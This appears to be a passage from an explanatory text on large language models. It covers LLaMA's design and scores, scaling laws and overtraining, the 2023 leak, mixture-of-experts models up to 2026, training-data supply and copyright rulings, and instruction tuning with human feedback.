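Like GPT-3, LLaMA rescales the vectors before each attention and feed-forward step instead of after it, which makes training more stable. It uses a simple method called RMSNorm, which divides every number in a vector by the vector's root mean square. For example, (3, 4, 0, 0) has a root mean square of 2.5 and becomes (1.2, 1.6, 0, 0). RMSNorm then multiplies each number by a factor that the model learns in training.

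The feed-forward step uses SwiGLU, as in Google's PaLM. It multiplies the vector x by two matrices, W and V, and uses one result to scale the other:

FeedForward(x) = (Swish(xW) ⊙ xV) U

Here ⊙ multiplies two vectors number by number, and Swish(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). Where Swish gives a value near zero, it shrinks the matching number in xV to near zero. A third matrix, U, returns the vector to its original length. Meta made each matrix two-thirds as large as in the two-matrix design to keep the parameter count the same.

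LLaMA encodes word order with the rotary method from GPT-J. Its tokeniser splits every number into single digits, so "2023" becomes four tokens.

### Scores against GPT-3, Chinchilla and PaLM

The scores below are percentages. The prompts include no examples for the first seven tests, 64 for Natural Questions, and five for MMLU. OpenBookQA and ARC consist of science questions, and GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems.

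| Test | LLaMA-13B | GPT-3 | LLaMA-65B | Chinchilla (70 billion) | PaLM (540 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 78.1 | 60.5 | 85.3 | 83.7 | 88.0 |
| PIQA | 80.1 | 81.0 | 82.8 | 81.8 | 82.3 |
| HellaSwag | 79.2 | 78.9 | 84.2 | 80.8 | 83.4 |
| Winogrande | 73.0 | 70.2 | 77.0 | 74.9 | 81.1 |
| ARC, easy | 74.8 | 68.8 | 78.9 | – | 76.6 |
| ARC, challenge | 52.7 | 51.4 | 56.0 | – | 53.0 |
| OpenBookQA | 56.4 | 57.6 | 60.2 | – | 53.4 |
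| Natural Questions | 31.9 | 29.9 | 39.9 | 35.5 | 39.6 |
| GSM8K | 17.8 | – | 50.9 | – | 56.5 |
| MMLU | 46.9 | 43.9 | 63.4 | 67.5 | 69.3 |

LLaMA-13B beat GPT-3 on seven of the nine tests for which both have scores. Its margin on BoolQ is large, but on the other six zero-shot tests it averages only 1.4 points, and the GPT-3 scores come from OpenAI's own evaluation in 2020. It is safer to call the two models roughly equal, which is still remarkable because GPT-3 is 13 times the size of LLaMA-13B.

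Longer training probably doesn't explain all of this. The corrected formula predicts a loss of 2.05 for LLaMA-13B and 2.01 for GPT-3, and DeepMind's published constants also give GPT-3 a slightly lower loss. The formula describes models trained on DeepMind's text and is unreliable for a model as large relative to its training data as GPT-3, but the predictions suggest that LLaMA's data, design or training method also helped.

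LLaMA-65B beat Chinchilla on every zero-shot test that has scores for both. The paper's text lists BoolQ as an exception, but its table shows LLaMA-65B ahead on that test too. LLaMA-65B also roughly matched PaLM on most tests with about a fifth of the training compute.

LLaMA-65B's most disappointing result was on MMLU, where it scored four points below Chinchilla and six below PaLM. Touvron and colleagues suggested that it had trained on too few books and academic papers. It had 177 gigabytes of them, while the other models had up to 2 terabytes of books. The researchers thought the amount of such text might also explain why Gopher did so much better than GPT-3 on MMLU but not on other tests. The explanation is plausible for a test based on exam questions, but nobody tested it by training a LLaMA on more books. A general lack of factual knowledge seems an unlikely cause, since LLaMA-65B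 recalled more facts than Chinchilla on Natural Questions. Brief fine-tuning on instructions raised its MMLU score to 68.9, so part of the problem may have been how it handled the questions.

Average toxicity, scored automatically from 0 to 1, was 0.106 for the smallest LLaMA model and 0.128 for the largest. The largest model's score rose to 0.141 when the prompt asked for a polite and respectful answer.

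### A scaling law with running costs

Touvron and colleagues did not say how small a model should be for a given amount of use. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, worked this out by turning DeepMind's problem around. They fixed the loss and looked for the N and D that minimise the total compute,

6ND + 2NT

where T is the number of tokens the model will process in use. With DeepMind's formula for the loss, the minimum lies where

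α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β × (1 + T/3D)

This is the condition for Chinchilla's optimum with one extra factor. If nobody uses the model, T is zero and the factor is 1. If running the model takes as much compute as training it, the factor is 2, and the best model is smaller and trains for longer. No general formula gives N and D directly, so Sardana and colleagues found them numerically.

In one example, a developer wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model and expects the model to process 2 trillion tokens in use. The number of training tokens for the 7-billion-parameter model is calculated from the reported saving.

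| | 13 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 0.58 trillion | 1.2 trillion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 4.5 × 10²² | 5.2 × 10²² |
| Running compute (FLOP) | 5.2 × 10²² | 2.8 × 10²² |
| Total (FLOP) | 9.7 × 10²² | 8.0 × 10²² |

The smaller model saves 17 percent, and it is very close to LLaMA-7B in size and training tokens. The result does not depend on the errors in DeepMind's constants, since the saving is about 28 percent with the corrected constants and 20 tokens per parameter for the larger model.

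Training a smaller model for longer can save proportionally much more money than compute, because chips typically reach about half their top speed in training but can drop to 1 percent when they generate text one token at a time. Sardana and colleagues estimate that a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model serving 2 trillion tokens would use only 1.3 percent more compute than the best alternative of the same quality, but cost 36 percent more than the cheapest. Their main conclusion is that a developer who expects about a billion requests should train a smaller model for longer than DeepMind's rule suggests. The developer must therefore forecast demand before training starts, which few can do with any confidence.

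Parameter count is also an imperfect guide to running costs. *Scaling Laws Meet Model Architecture* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-1.5B generates text faster than the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B because their designs differ.

### How far longer training can go

Researchers call a model overtrained when it is trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, but van Duijn and colleagues explain that developers now often do this on purpose. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models to test whether longer training eventually stops helping. The loss of their smallest model, with 150 million parameters, was still falling at 10,000 tokens per parameter. However, formulas fitted to runs with at most 100 tokens per parameter overestimated the benefit of such long training.

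They took the falling losses as evidence against a minimum size below which a model can never match a given larger one. But a smaller model's loss can keep falling without ever reaching the larger model's. DeepMind's formula implies a minimum, because more text doesn't reduce the size penalty. In the example above, the minimum is about 1.3 billion parameters.

The loss from more moderate overtraining looks predictable. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) used experiments with 300 times less compute to predict the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, or about 640 tokens per parameter.

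The need for fine-tuning may limit training length sooner. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, 2025) fine-tuned copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, saved at different points in its training. After instruction tuning, the copy trained on 3 trillion tokens scored over 2 percent worse on several benchmarks than the copy trained on 2.3 trillion, although it had been better before tuning. Their experiments on tiny models suggest that longer training makes the parameters more sensitive to any later change. They saw no such loss in 7-billion-parameter models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 per parameter. LLaMA-7B was trained on 149 tokens per parameter, so it was probably well within the safe range.

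Letting a model try several times favours small models even more. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A small model that is right 20 percent of the time has an 89 percent chance of being right at least once in ten attempts, which take as much compute as one attempt by a model ten times larger. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, added the number of attempts to the scaling law and found that the best models were far smaller and trained for far longer than under DeepMind's rule. Their models all had fewer than 1 billion parameters, though, and their measure counts a question as solved if any attempt is right, whereas in practice a person or program has to pick out the right answer.

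### The leak

In *Introducing LLaMA*, published on 24 February 2023, Meta offered the model's parameters only to researchers it approved case by case, under a non-commercial licence. On 3 March, someone posted a link to a copy on the forum 4chan, and people spread it through file-sharing networks. According to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, this was the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model.

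LLaMA's small sizes made it cheap to run and easy to copy and use. At two bytes per parameter, the 7-billion-parameter model takes up about 13 gigabytes. LLaMA-13B runs on a single V100 GPU, whereas OPT-175B needs 16. Meta had some copies taken down, but it could not recall the rest. Within weeks, other groups had released fine-tuned versions, such as Stanford's Alpaca.

In CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, a Meta spokesperson defended the release strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution thought the leak had produced the worst combination, since the model was still relatively closed to the general public but available to anyone who wanted to misuse it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worried that wider distribution made it more likely that someone would discover an unknown dangerous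 ability. The article warned of spam and disinformation, but the only use it described was imitating Star Trek characters. In June 2023, US Senators Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to Meta to ask how it had assessed the risks (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023).

### RedPajama

The leak gave people the parameters but not the training text or a licence for commercial use. In April 2023, Together AI and several research groups released RedPajama, a 1.2-trillion-token reconstruction of LLaMA's dataset.

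Weber, Fu and colleagues (2024) explain in *RedPajama* that Meta did not specify in its paper which Common Crawl collections it had used or give details of its classifier. They chose five collections, trained a new classifier on 300,000 pages cited by Wikipedia, and set its threshold to keep about as much text as in LLaMA's version. Their GitHub portion had 59 billion tokens, well below the 98 billion implied by Meta's figures. They later withdrew Books3 because of copyright problems.

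To test the RedPajama dataset, the team trained a model with the same design as Pythia-7B, which EleutherAI had trained on 300 billion tokens of the Pile. Together AI's *RedPajama training progress at 440 billion tokens* (2023) reported a HELM score of 0.416 for the new model and 0.400 for Pythia-7B, and concluded that RedPajama was the better dataset. But the new model had trained on almost 50% more tokens, and after 300 billion the two were about equal. The comparison at 300 billion was somewhat unfair to RedPajama, because the new model's learning rate was still high at that point.

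The finished 7-billion-parameter model, trained on 1 trillion tokens in an attempt to reproduce LLaMA from Meta's published recipe, scored 4.1 points below LLaMA-7B on HELM. Weber and colleagues blamed the gap on differences in the data and on their older V100 GPUs, which do not support bfloat16 and so required a lower learning rate. The model fell behind only on tests that compare the probabilities of given answers, and did about as well as LLaMA-7B when it had to write the answer itself.

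Other developers soon trained models on RedPajama. By May 2023, an openly licensed model called OpenLLaMA had been trained on an initial 200 billion tokens of the dataset (Willison, 2023). OLMo and Snowflake's Arctic were later trained on parts of it.

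## Model sizes and training data since LLaMA, 2023–2026

Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, more than either RedPajama or the dataset for its first LLaMA models contained. It released Llama 2 in July 2023 under a licence that allowed nearly everyone to use it commercially. Loss was still falling for every model size when training stopped, and Meta used about 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3, released nine months later.

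The last two columns of the table are calculated. Qwen3-0.6B, from Alibaba, is an extreme example of a recent small model.

| Model | Released | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | July 2023 | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 286 | 8.4 × 10²² |
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 29 | 8.4 × 10²³ |
| Llama 3 8B | April 2024 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 7.2 × 10²³ |
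| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 214 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Qwen3-0.6B | April 2025 | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 60,000 | 1.3 × 10²³ |

Meta chose the size of its 405-billion-parameter model with DeepMind's equal-compute method. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Dubey et al., 2024), Meta trained small models with compute budgets (C) from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOP and found that the best number of training tokens grew as C^0.53. Extrapolating to a budget 3,800 times the largest of these gave 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, or 41 tokens per parameter. This is about twice DeepMind's ratio, which is unsurprising because the ratio varies so much with the data and training recipe.

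The 8-billion-parameter model was trained on nearly 50 times as many tokens per parameter as the 405-billion-parameter model. Meta estimated its compute-optimal amount at about 200 billion tokens and said that it was still improving at 15 trillion. Alibaba trained Qwen3-0.6B on far more tokens per parameter. The compute used, about 40 percent of GPT-3's, could have trained a 33-billion-parameter model at DeepMind's ratio. That model would surely have predicted text better, but it would have been too large to run on a phone.

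A developer can also make a model cheaper to run without changing its size. *Scaling Laws Meet Model Architecture* kept N and D fixed and varied the network's proportions. Longer vectors and a smaller share of parameters in attention speed up generation, but the loss rises if either change is taken too far. The best designs generated up to 42 percent more tokens per second than Llama 3.2's design at the same training budget.

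### How a router picks experts

Mixture of experts is another way to reduce the compute needed to run a model. The model stays large but uses only part of its network for each token. Attention is unchanged, but each layer has many smaller feed-forward networks, called experts, instead of a single one, and a router that picks a few of them.

Suppose a layer has four experts and uses two per token. The router multiplies the vector x for "beautiful" by a small matrix with one row per expert, and a softmax turns the four results into 50, 30, 15 and 5 percent. The program runs only the first two experts and rescales their weights to add up to 1:

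y = 0.625 × Expert₁(x) + 0.375 × Expert₂(x)

The model doesn't run the other two experts for this token. The next token may go to different experts, and the next layer makes a new choice for "beautiful". During training, the backward pass adjusts the chosen experts and the router, since the router's weights affect the output. Many models add a shared expert that processes every token.

The term "expert" is slightly misleading. When the French developer Mistral AI examined its Mixtral model in 2024, it found that the experts were not clearly divided by subject.

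Mixture-of-experts models are older than LLaMA. GShard, a Google translation model from 2020, had over 600 billion parameters and sent each token to two experts, according to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026). Developers have since used larger numbers of experts. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, uses 8 of its 384 experts for each token, and its successor, Kimi K3, uses 16 of 896.

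Training can go wrong if the router sends too many tokens to a few experts. Those experts learn more and so attract still more tokens, while others go unused. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, addressed this by adding an adjustable number to each expert's score when choosing experts. It lowered the number by a fixed step if the expert had received too many tokens and raised it by the same step if the expert had received too few.

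The American company Arcee AI had trouble with that method when it trained Trinity Large, which has 256 experts and uses four per token. The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital* explains that the correction was the same size whether an expert was slightly or massively overloaded. The balance never settled, some experts stopped being used at all, and the model stopped improving. Arcee then made the corrections proportional to the imbalance and smoothed them over time. Training became stable, but the company was short of time and introduced five other fixes at once, so nobody knows how much this one contributed. For Kimi K3, Moonshot instead calculated the adjustments directly from the distribution of router scores, according to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*.

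### Total and active parameters in DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 61 layers, and 58 of them use experts. Each expert consists of three matrices of 7,168 by 2,048 numbers, or 44 million parameters. A layer has 256 experts for the router to choose from and one shared expert. Each token uses eight of the 256 plus the shared one:

All experts: 58 × 257 × 44 million ≈ 656 billion

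Experts used by one token: 58 × 9 × 44 million ≈ 23 billion

Attention, the three ordinary layers and the embeddings add between 14 and 15 billion parameters, all of which are used for every token. DeepSeek-V3 therefore has 671 billion total parameters and about 37 billion active ones. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) gives the same two figures for R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built on V3.

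A model's total and active parameter counts can change independently. The developers of A.X K2, part of a South Korean government project, increased the number of experts per layer from 192 to 256. According to *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), this raised the total to 688 billion parameters but left the active count at 33 billion, because each token still uses the same number of experts.

The active count belongs in C ≈ 6ND, because idle experts do no work. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, DeepSeek-V3 took

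6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The total count would give 6.0 × 10²⁵, 18 times as much, but DeepSeek's hardware figures rule that out. The company reported 2.79 million GPU-hours of training on Nvidia H800s. The lower estimate therefore implies about 330 trillion operations per second on each GPU, a third of the chip's top speed with 16-bit numbers. The higher estimate would require nearly 6,000 trillion, about three times the chip's top speed even with 8-bit numbers.

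Tokens per parameter is ambiguous for a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 400 tokens per active parameter, which would suggest heavy overtraining, but only 22 per total parameter, which is close to Chinchilla's ratio of 20. DeepMind fitted the Chinchilla rule to models that use all their parameters for every token, so neither figure can be compared directly with it.

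Idle experts still take up memory, because the model may use them for the next token. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 fills 671 gigabytes. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerator chips for serving Kimi K3 (Kimi, 2026). Mixture of experts is therefore attractive to a company that serves many users from one cluster, but much less so to someone with a single GPU.

### Open-weight models up to late 2026

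Meta kept Llama 3 dense, so every token uses every parameter, to make training as stable as possible. It adopted mixture of experts for Llama 4 in April 2025, and most large open models now use this design. The table gives developers' figures, with the last two columns calculated from active parameters. A dash means the developer's model card or product page lists no token count.

| Model | Released | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Training compute (FLOP) |
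|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 400 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 400 billion | 17 billion | 22 trillion | 1,290 | 2.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1.04 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 480 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Trinity Large | early 2026 | 400 billion | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1,310 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
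| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | June 2026 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 710 | 6.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Inkling (Thinking Machines Lab) | July 2026 | 975 billion | 41 billion | 45 trillion | 1,100 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | – | – | – |
| A.X K2 (SK Telecom) | July 2026 | 688 billion | 33 billion | 8.2 trillion | 250 | 1.6 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | August 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 32 trillion | 650 | 9.4 × 10²⁴ |
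| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | 1.05 trillion | 52 billion | – | – | – |

Total parameter counts are now many times GPT-3's 175 billion, but each of these models uses fewer than 175 billion for any single token. From DeepSeek-V3 to Kimi K3, the total grew about fourfold and the active count not quite threefold. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) gives 675 billion total and 41 billion active parameters for the previous Mistral Large. Its successor has over 50 percent more total parameters but only about a quarter more active ones, according to Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026).

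Llama 3.1 405B took over three times as much training compute as any model in the table with a listed token count, although it is older than all of them. Kimi K3 would have needed about 61 trillion training tokens to match that compute. A model trained with more compute is not necessarily better, however. *Kimi K3* (2026) claims that changes in architecture, data and training made the model's scaling about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2's, though this is Moonshot's own measurement.

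These figures cover only pre-training, and later training can change a model considerably without adding parameters. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that three extra weeks of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks, raised Mistral Large 4's score on a coding test from 28 to 41 percent.

### Models of unknown size

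The series of record-sized models that began with BERT stops after PaLM in 2022. In March 2023, OpenAI left GPT-4's size, training compute and data out of its report on the model, citing competition and safety. Two months later, CNBC obtained internal documents that put Google's PaLM 2 at 340 billion parameters and 3.6 trillion training tokens, neither of which Google had announced. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now do not publish the sizes of their leading models, and Meta also withheld the size of Muse Spark, its proprietary model from April 2026. Charts of the largest models after 2022 therefore include only those whose developers chose to publish a size.

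Open weights reveal how many parameters a model has but not what data the developer trained it on. For example, Mistral AI's *Mistral Small 4* gives the model's total size and number of experts, while NVIDIA's *Mistral Small 4 119B A6B* lists the collection of the model's training data as undisclosed.

Outsiders have to estimate what developers don't disclose. In September 2025, Epoch AI argued that GPT-5 had taken less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. If so, GPT-5 broke the usual pattern of each GPT generation using more compute than the model before it. Epoch AI's explanation was that reinforcement learning for reasoning had become a much better use of extra compute than pre-training. It estimated that a developer could pre-train with about a tenth of the compute and make up the difference with reinforcement learning.

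If pre-training takes 100 units of compute for a very large model and 10 for a smaller one, adding 10 units of reinforcement learning to the smaller model brings its total to only 20. OpenAI could also finish the smaller model sooner and serve it more cheaply. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to resume the growth, as reinforcement learning came to use as much compute as pre-training and OpenAI acquired more chips. OpenAI released GPT-6 in September 2026 without giving its size, so this prediction is hard to check.

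### How much text is left

Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI predicted in 2022 that developers would run out of high-quality text before 2026. In *Will We Run Out of Data?* (2024), they moved the date to between 2026 and 2032. Their new estimate of the usable stock of public human-written text was about 300 trillion tokens (range 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion).

The estimate starts from about 510 trillion tokens on the indexed web. Villalobos and colleagues judged that 10 to 40 percent of this, after removing duplicates, was good enough for training, and that training on it repeatedly could have the same effect as having three to five times as much text. For example, if a fifth is usable and repetition triples its effect, the total is equivalent to 306 trillion tokens. Their later date came mostly from allowing repetition and counting text they had previously considered too poor, rather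 than from growth in the amount people had written.

Inkling's 45 trillion tokens are about 15 percent of 300 trillion. Developers run short of good text much sooner than that figure suggests, because they discard much of what they collect. In *DataComp-LM* (2024), Li and colleagues started with 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl and kept about 3.8 trillion. Their most important filter was a simple classifier trained to recognise text resembling clear answers and explanations, and they kept the top 10 percent of the documents it scored.

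A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2.6 trillion tokens, mostly from this set, scored 64 percent on MMLU. LLaMA-65B had scored 63.4 percent with nine times the parameters and five times the compute. The gain came mainly from filtering out text. Although it is too large to dismiss, some of it is probably specific to exams, since a filter that favours explanations also favours what MMLU tests.

### Repeating text

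Developers who filter their data strictly can train on the remaining text more than once. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) tested this with about 400 training runs on up to 900 billion tokens. In one comparison of models with 8.7 billion parameters, four passes through 44 billion tokens produced a final loss only 0.5 percent higher than a single pass through 178 billion.

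They replaced D in DeepMind's formula with an effective number of tokens, D′, which counts each repeat for less than the one before:

D′ = U + 15.4 × U × (1 − e^(−R/15.4))

U is the number of distinct tokens and R is the number of passes after the first. For 100 billion distinct tokens, the formula gives:

| Passes | Tokens processed | Worth in fresh tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 billion | 100 billion |
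| 4 | 400 billion | 373 billion |
| 16 | 1.6 trillion | 1.06 trillion |
| 40 | 4 trillion | 1.52 trillion |
| No limit | No limit | 1.64 trillion |

Training on the same text four times is nearly as good as training on the same amount of fresh text. Going from 16 passes to 40 requires processing another 2.4 trillion tokens but adds the equivalent of less than half a trillion tokens of fresh text. Muennighoff and colleagues also found that replacing up to half the text with computer code did not make the model worse at ordinary language tasks, so code can roughly double a small supply of text.

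In practice, too much repetition can do harm, because a large network starts to memorise a small dataset. Bryant and Liu proposed a formula that allows for this. In this section's notation, it is

L = E + (L₀ − E) × h / (1 + h), where h = a/N^α + b/D^β + c × N^γ/U^δ

L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing. The first two terms of h penalize small models and short training, as in DeepMind's formula. The third grows with model size and shrinks as distinct text is added. Any fixed dataset therefore has a best model size, and a larger model does worse however long it trains.

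The formula had the lowest typical error in 16 of 18 tests of predicting larger runs, including the tests on Muennighoff and colleagues' data. One of the two exceptions was on simple children's stories, the only text on which Bryant and Liu had trained language models themselves. The formula also accounts for the price of data. When new text costs more, the cheapest plan is to buy less and repeat it more often.

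### Rewriting text with other models

Developers can also have a model rewrite existing text, for example by turning a rambling forum post into an encyclopedia entry or a list of questions and answers. Other models generated more than 8 trillion of Trinity Large's 17 trillion training tokens, according to The Decoder. About 6.5 trillion of these were rewritten web pages, 1 trillion were in various languages and 0.8 trillion were code. Maini and colleagues found in *Rephrasing the Web* (2024) that mixing such rewrites with the original pages let a model reach the same performance about three times faster.

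In an experiment described in *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot compared repeating training text with rewriting it. A model trained on ten passes through the same encyclopedia-style text answered 23.8 percent of the questions in a factual test correctly. The score was 28.9 percent with one pass through ten different rewrites, and 27.4 percent with ten passes through a single rewrite, so a single rewrite produced most of the gain.

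Shumailov and colleagues (2024) warned that models gradually lose rare information and degrade when each generation is trained on the output of the last. Their experiments mostly replaced human text with generated text. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that the damage stayed limited when generated text was added to the original human text instead. Trinity Large is closer to the second case, because about half its training tokens were not synthetic and most of the rest were rewrites of human pages. But a rewrite contains only the facts in the original plus whatever the rewriting model adds, accurate or not, so rewriting increases the amount of text more than the amount of knowledge in it.

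### LLaMA's mix and Olmo 3's

Olmo 3, which the Allen Institute for AI released in November 2025, has one of the few recent training sets that anyone can download. Its main pre-training stage used a mix of 5.9 trillion tokens, over four times the size of LLaMA-65B's training set.

| Kind of text | LLaMA | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 82% | 76.1% |
| Scientific and other documents extracted from PDFs | – | 13.6% |
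| Code | 4.5% | 6.9% |
| Web pages with mathematics | – | 2.6% |
| Scientific preprints | 2.5% | 0.9% |
| Wikipedia | 4.5% | 0.04% |
| Books | 4.5% | – |
| Stack Exchange | 2% | – |

The web is still by far the largest source. The PDFs are the biggest addition, at about 800 billion tokens, more than half the number used to train LLaMA-65B. Wikipedia's share has fallen to almost nothing, partly because Wikipedia hasn't grown with the rest of the mix. Meta moved further towards technical text with Llama 3, using about 25 percent mathematics and reasoning tokens and 17 percent code.

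Olmo 3's main mix has no separate collection of books, whereas LLaMA's included Books3.

### Books in court

Authors sued both Meta and Anthropic over copied books, and two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on the cases in the same week of June 2025. In the Anthropic case, Judge William Alsup found that training a model on books and scanning purchased printed books were both fair use, an exception to copyright, but that keeping a permanent library of more than 7 million pirated copies was not. Anthropic's downloads had included Books3. In September 2025, the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion for about 480,000 books, roughly $3,000 each, and to destroy the pirated files.

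In the Meta case, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer on training, but on the narrower ground that the 13 authors had not produced evidence that Llama harmed the market for their books. He thought authors with better evidence would often win, since a model can produce large numbers of competing books. Neither ruling binds other courts, so the legality of training on books without permission remained unsettled in the United States. It was clearer that where developers got their copies could matter legally.

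A large company can afford lawful copies of books. At roughly 130,000 tokens per book, a trillion tokens would require 7.7 million books. Buying used copies at $10 each would cost about $77 million before scanning, compared with $23 billion at the settlement's rate of about $3,000 per book.

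## Adapting a model by further training

Pre-training teaches a model only to continue text, which left OPT poor at following instructions. BERT's users had to fine-tune a separate copy for each task. In 2021, two groups each fine-tuned a single model on many tasks written as instructions instead, and tested whether it could follow instructions for other tasks.

### Tasks rewritten as instructions

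In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), Wei, Bosma and colleagues at Google started with a pre-trained version of LaMDA, a decoder-only model with 137 billion parameters. They wrote ten templates for each of 62 existing datasets. One template might be a question about whether "The hotel was noisy" follows from "The guests left early", with the possible answers listed. In up to three templates per dataset, they reversed the task, for example by asking for a film review with a given sentiment.

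A fair test of the resulting model, FLAN, required tasks unlike those it was trained on. RTE is easy for a model already trained on MNLI, since both involve judging whether one sentence follows from another. Wei and colleagues therefore grouped the datasets into 12 clusters by type of task and withheld a whole cluster at a time. To test FLAN on entailment, they tuned a copy without any entailment datasets, and also left out paraphrase detection because it was too similar.

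With no examples in the prompt, FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, and on ten it did so even when GPT-3 was given examples. These counts use whichever prompt template did best on a development set, so they still depend on some labelled data. The tuning was brief, at about 250 million tokens. It helped little with tasks that amount to finishing a sentence, where FLAN beat the untuned model on only three of seven.

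Tuning improved performance on withheld tasks for models with 68 and 137 billion parameters but worsened it for models with 8 billion or fewer. Wei and colleagues suggested that learning about 40 tasks had used up the smaller models' capacity.

T0 is evidence against such a general limit. In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) produced T0 by tuning an 11-billion-parameter T5, withholding four kinds of task: entailment, working out what a pronoun refers to, sentence completion, and distinguishing the meanings of a word. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 withheld datasets with a sixteenth of the parameters, and a 3-billion-parameter version also benefited from the tuning. The team suggested that the results might differ from FLAN's because T5 was pre-trained to fill gaps in text and because T0's prompts, written by 36 volunteers,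 were more varied. The first explanation fits Wang and colleagues' later finding that encoder-decoders gain most from this kind of tuning.

Sanh and colleagues reported T0's median score across all prompts for a dataset, which is a stricter test than choosing the best one. They also tried ten prompts for RTE on OpenAI's Davinci. Davinci scored 58.8 percent with OpenAI's own prompt, but its median score with the other nine was 53 percent, close to guessing. A published score for an untuned model may therefore depend heavily on the wording of the prompt.

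### Human preferences and InstructGPT

FLAN and T0 were trained on datasets with known answers, but only about 18 percent of requests from OpenAI's customers were for classification or question answering, while 57 percent were for open-ended writing or brainstorming. A request for a story about a bear at the beach has no correct answer, but people can say which of two stories they prefer. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used such preferences to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

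They hired about 40 contractors and trained the model in three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with these answers.
2. For another 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the models' answers. The team used the rankings to train a reward model, a 6-billion-parameter network that gives each answer a score.
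3. The tuned GPT-3 answered 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely.

A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs. For each pair, the reward model's loss is

loss = −ln σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here r₁ is the score of the answer the contractor preferred and r₂ is the score of the other. If the scores are 1.5 and 0.5, the reward model gives a 73 percent probability to the contractor's choice, and the loss is 0.31. With the scores reversed, the loss is 1.31.

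The reward model only approximates what people like, so the third step could end up producing strange text that happens to score well. To limit this, Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score:

reward = r − β × ln(P_new / P_old)

P_new is the probability the model now assigns to the answer, P_old is the probability it assigned before the third step, and β sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that has become much more likely needs a correspondingly higher score to offset the penalty.

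Contractors preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They preferred the full-sized InstructGPT to GPT-3 85 percent of the time, and 71 percent of the time when GPT-3 had examples in its prompt. Raters who had produced none of the training data gave similar results. Many test prompts came from people already using early InstructGPT models, which put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but the results were much the same on prompts written for GPT-3. For the full-sized model, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together took less than 2 percent of the compute used to train GPT-3.

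Parameter count is therefore a poor guide to usefulness when models have had different further training. A customer would have got better answers from the smaller model, which also took about 1/135 as much compute to run. But further training had not given the small model the large one's knowledge. Before that training, the larger GPT-3 model had scored more than twice as high as the smaller one on TriviaQA, and a few thousand demonstrations cannot supply that many facts. The ratings measured how well the answers suited typical requests, for which following the instruction often matters more than knowing obscure facts.

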